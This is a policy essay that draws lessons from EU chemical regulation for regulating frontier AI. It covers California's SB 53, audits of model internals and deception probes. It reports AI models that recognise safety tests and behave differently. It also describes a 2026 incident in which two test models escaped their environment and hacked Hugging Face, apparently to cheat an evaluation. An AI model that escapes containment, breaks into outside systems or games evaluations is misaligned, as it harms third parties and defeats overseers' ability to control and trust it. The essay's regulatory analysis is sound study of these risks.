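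Nobody has published the total cost for skin allergy alone. The European Commission spent about €36 million running the reference laboratory between 2012 and 2016. In that period the laboratory and its international partners completed validation studies of 11 methods for various hazards, and industry or other organisations validated another nine. EU programmes also provided €350 million for 69 research projects under way during those years, and industry added an estimated €115 million or more to 13 of them. The Commission counted about a thousand scientific papers and thirty patents or similar rights from the older projects, but it had no data on how many of the projects had affected regulation.

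The EU provided nearly €1.5 billion over two decades for research on alternatives, according to the European Commission's June 2026 roadmap on animal testing. Yet the people the Commission consulted named a lack of money for validation as one reason new methods were not coming into use. A university researcher can build a career on inventing a test, but gains less from validating one by sending the same twenty chemicals to four laboratories. A company that pays for validation also helps its competitors.

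The complexity of the biology is an obstacle, as well as money. The Commission's roadmap attributes the success with skin allergy to how well scientists understand its mechanism. But repeated doses of a chemical can damage almost any organ, and a substance can reduce fertility through hormones, sperm, eggs or the womb. ECHA wants methods for these hazards to show firmly whether a substance is harmful or harmless, and to translate changes in cells into a safe dose for a person. No set of non-animal tests can do that yet, so animal studies remain the standard requirement for both hazards.

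## How far the chemical record applies to AI

Some of REACH's failures came from conditions that AI regulators don't face, such as thousands of companies and a huge stock of old products. Other failures could be worse for AI, because there is no agreed way to test a model's internals and a model may be obsolete before the checks are finished.

Few people have compared AI law with chemical law. One blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, suggests a version of REACH for well-defined uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Companies would register their systems, follow agreed test protocols, and share data and costs. The author calls this a thought experiment and concedes it might suit only a few uses with similar data requirements.

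Drug regulation is a more common model. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar case for large general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023) and proposed funding the oversight with industry fees.

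Opponents expect delays. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports a warning from Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, that models would wait in long queues for approval, as Americans do for driving licences at the DMV, while China went ahead. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. That is a fair answer to the claim that regulation destroys competition, but health inspectors know which hazards to look for in a kitchen. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that the rules for aircraft and medical devices work partly because engineers understand fairly well how these products fail, and because physics and chemistry limit what they can do. Frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.

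### Where AI is easier to regulate

By the end of 2017 ECHA had received about 65,000 dossiers from more than 12,000 companies. By contrast, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers that published frontier safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Suppose each of them releases five major models a year, and that checking one filing takes five specialists 20 working days. That comes to

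12 × 5 × 5 × 20 = 6,000 working days,

or about 27 full-time staff. Even if the true figure is three times as high, a regulator could afford to read every filing, whereas ECHA has to choose a sample.

Old products are also less of a problem for AI. REACH had to cover about 100,000 older substances that might stay on the market for decades. Developers retire most of their models within a few years, so a law could exempt existing models without leaving a permanent gap, except for models whose weights are public.

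Experiments are also much easier to repeat on a model than on a rat. Repeated animal tests of the same substance sometimes give different results, but a regulator with the developer's weights and code can rerun an experiment on an identical copy of the model and should get almost exactly the same result. Such a check would make fabricated results like Industrial Bio-Test's hard to hide.

A drawback of having few developers is that it would be harder for a regulator to refuse one. ECHA can reject a solvent dossier without anyone outside the industry noticing, but a regulator that held back a leading AI model would face pressure from the company, its investors and probably its government.

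### Where AI is harder to regulate

REACH starts from a list of standard tests. A company either does the test or explains why it used something else, which REACH calls an adaptation, and officials can judge the explanation against the standard test. No such list exists for a model's internals, and Lan and colleagues find no widely accepted and consistently enforced system for auditing interpretability experiments. Under rules like REACH's, every interpretability filing would therefore be an adaptation that officials could not compare with a standard test.

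One proposal is for researchers to keep reviewing studies after publication, on a shared platform that also collects failed replications and negative results. This suits a young field better than a fixed manual does. But a developer needs to know which version of the guidelines applies to its filing, so a regulator would have to periodically issue a fixed version.

Chemical evidence also stays useful for longer than evidence about an AI model. A good fertility study of a solvent will still be useful in twenty years because the molecule will be the same. AI models change faster. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. ECHA has 12 months just to draft a request for missing data, and on that timetable an AI regulator would be asking about a model that few people still used. Companies that sell the same chemical can also share one study. No two AI developers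 sell the same model, so developers can share methods but must produce new results for each model.

The most important difference is that a model, unlike a chemical, may recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. That strengthens the case for examining a model's internals, but developers can game internal evidence too. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a company could produce a neat internal representation for the auditor's probe to find, while the model's behaviour depended on something else.

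Even an honest developer's probe can flag far more honest answers than deceptive ones. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose a model gives a million answers and 100 are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. An auditor could still use the probe to decide which answers to investigate, but not to declare a model deceptive.

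Regulators also have trouble finding people who can judge this evidence. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 didn't create a dedicated regulator. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Few people have the right skills, and some of them move between government and AI companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves bring the state expertise it needs, but officials may be reluctant to offend a company they hope to work for.

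### What developers have filed in California

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and offers some direct evidence of what AI companies do when a law makes them disclose. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that developers can put the required report on a new model inside a system card. Other documents aren't made public. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that summaries of risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and that public-records laws don't cover incident reports.

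| Document | Who sees it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | The wording, and how it changes |
| Report on a new model | Everyone | The claims, but usually not the tests behind them |
| Summary of risks from internal use | The emergency office | Nothing |
| Incident report | The emergency office | Only an annual summary without names, starting in 2027 |

Seth and Sankarapu put SB 53 in their worst category for independent verification, because checking claims about catastrophic risk would require access that outside evaluators don't routinely have.

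The frameworks are easier to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Zhu compared successive versions to see whether companies told readers what they had changed. Eight of the revisions came with some explanation and made 392 significant changes to the companies' commitments. For 64% of these changes, readers would not have learned from the explanation in which direction the particular commitment had changed. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general area counts as disclosure. Among changes to existing commitments, including those in revisions without any explanation, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind,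 for example, dropped the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

These numbers are somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the classification, no person other than Zhu checked it independently, and the models often disagreed about whether a change had been announced fully or only partly. The finding that companies mostly loosened their commitments seems more reliable than the exact 64%. The share of unannounced changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made any difference.

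SB 53 requires a developer to justify a significant change to its framework within 30 days, but the developer can explain why it revised the framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every significant change and its direction. A marked-up copy would largely meet this requirement. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, though not of its largest.

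Vague wording has made California's AI safety law hard to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but also called the wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026). In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that developers write the standards that others use to grade them. Under REACH, by contrast, companies must address a list of endpoints that they did not write.

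### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the attack, although California's SB 53 did not require it to (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). State officials agreed that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

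The gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as covering loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some thefts of model weights. A developer can therefore lose control of a model that then breaks into another company and have nothing to report as long as nobody gets hurt, which makes the rule a poor way to collect early warnings.

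After lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one expert suggests that the requirement could also hold back competitors. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a smaller company might be unable to bear.

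California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can produce much better evidence than a routine filing, but only after something has gone wrong and become public.

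The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider. It includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, and covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". People disagree about how far "indirectly" reaches. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on high-risk systems includes cases where a doctor harms a patient by relying on an AI system's faulty analysis. A very broad reading could overwhelm officials with reports of ordinary misuse, while a narrow one would let developers blame the user.

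The EU's Code of Practice also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, compared with California's usual 15 days for a critical incident. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that developers have only used internally. The same uncertainty would affect a rule on mechanistic evidence.

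The Carnegie report defends California's basic approach, in which developers choose how to manage risks and the government verifies the evidence they disclose. It recommends that the state strengthen the network of organisations that evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also stresses deciding early how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, because these decisions will shape the system for years.

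Eight days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed going further. It recommends that the state set the baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down. California has already passed laws on independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, so some of the institutions needed to check evidence before release may soon exist.

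### Six lessons from chemicals

The first lesson is that the regulator should read the evidence before the product goes on sale, which ECHA doesn't do in its completeness check. An AI regulator could confirm that the developer analysed the right weights, repeat the main experiments and judge whether the conclusions follow. The small number of filings makes this practical, but time is a constraint. If a model has six months of strong sales ahead of it, a six-week check takes up almost a quarter of that time, unless the developer submits most of the work during training.

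Second, approval should expire. REACH registrations last indefinitely, and many companies never update them. For AI, a fixed expiry date matters less than changes to the model, because a developer can retrain it or give it new tools a week after approval. Approval should therefore lapse when the weights change, when the model gains important new abilities to act, or when somebody shows that the accepted method doesn't work. Small updates could qualify for a quick check so that developers don't have a reason to delay security fixes.

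Companies should also have to justify substitute evidence before they benefit from it. Celanese sold its solvent for years while arguing that a study of a different chemical was good enough. An AI developer that relied on a smaller model or an earlier snapshot could be required by default to repeat the decisive experiments on the released model, unless the evaluator accepts the substitute in advance. There is less reason to be lenient with AI developers, because rerunning an experiment usually costs much less than a two-generation animal study.

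Publishing the filings would let other researchers find mistakes, as ECHA's database did for toxicology, but publication is riskier for AI. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the techniques used to check how a model refuses dangerous requests could help an attacker switch the refusals off. Developers could also train models against a published probe. The regulator could publish the protocol, the results, all failed attempts and the fingerprint of the weights, while keeping the probe and the test prompts secret until they were out of date.

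Toxicology laboratories usually work for the company whose product they test, and Industrial Bio-Test is an extreme example of what can go wrong. AI developers could instead pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the evaluator and pay it whatever the result. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it wouldn't create more evaluators, and the leading ones are mostly in the United States and Britain. If only four organisations can do the work and two already advise the developer, the regulator has only two independent ones to choose from.

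The last lesson, from the skin allergy tests, is to test a method blind before relying on it. For interpretability, this means trying the method on a mix of sound models and models with planted flaws, so that false alarms are counted as well as missed flaws. Seth and Sankarapu propose a smaller first step. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and support it with a probe, activation patching and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, using pass marks that an independent body had set beforehand, and publish the result even if the claim failed.

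They think parts of this are possible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but that the full protocol is not yet possible for models with more than about 400 billion, so they recommend a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement. A pilot would also give legislators some data on cost and reliability before they had to write those numbers into a law.

### A rule that combines them

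A law based on these lessons might work as follows:

1. It covers the largest developers and applies before a model's release or its extensive use inside the company, whichever comes first.
2. The developer files a safety case together with a small set of specified internal analyses, all performed on the model it intends to use. It reports every attempt, including those that failed.
3. The regulator assigns an evaluator and pays it from a levy on developers. The evaluator has 30 working days to repeat the main experiments and can read and alter activations.
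4. The model waits until the regulator decides that the analyses are sound and the safety case is convincing. If the regulator misses its deadline, the developer can ask a court to order a decision.
5. A clean internal scan counts in the model's favour only if the method has passed blind trials, and then only in proportion to its measured detection rate.
6. The regulator publishes the filing and its reasons, apart from material that would help attackers. Approval lapses after a year or an important change.

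Under this rule, developers would have to produce mechanistic evidence from the start, but they wouldn't have to prove that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. A worrying result would lead to more investigation instead of an automatic ban. Until a method had passed its trials, the safety case would have to rest mainly on other evidence, such as capability tests and monitoring.

It could still fail in several ways. A method could do well on planted flaws and badly on natural ones. Repeated attempts are another danger. Suppose a scan detects a flaw 70% of the time, and a developer keeps retraining its model and scanning it again without removing the cause. If the results are independent, the chance that the flawed model passes at least once in five attempts is

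1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The developer needn't intend to cheat, because it may sincerely believe that the last round of training solved the problem. The rule therefore requires developers to report failed attempts, but a company could run informal scans without reporting them. Keeping some of the evaluator's methods secret would help, as long as staff who left to work for a developer didn't share them.

The regulator might also create the queue that Sacks predicts. EPA's reviews of new chemicals often run late, and a court order can't give the agency the experts it lacks. Under pressure to move faster, officials could approve filings that merely look complete, and the system would end up much like REACH. A legislature could later weaken the rule, as New York did with the RAISE Act before it took effect.

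The rule would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models escaped while OpenAI was still evaluating them, which is when a developer would be gathering evidence for its filing. A law that controls release, or even extensive internal use, would need separate rules on containment and monitoring for models that nobody has approved yet.
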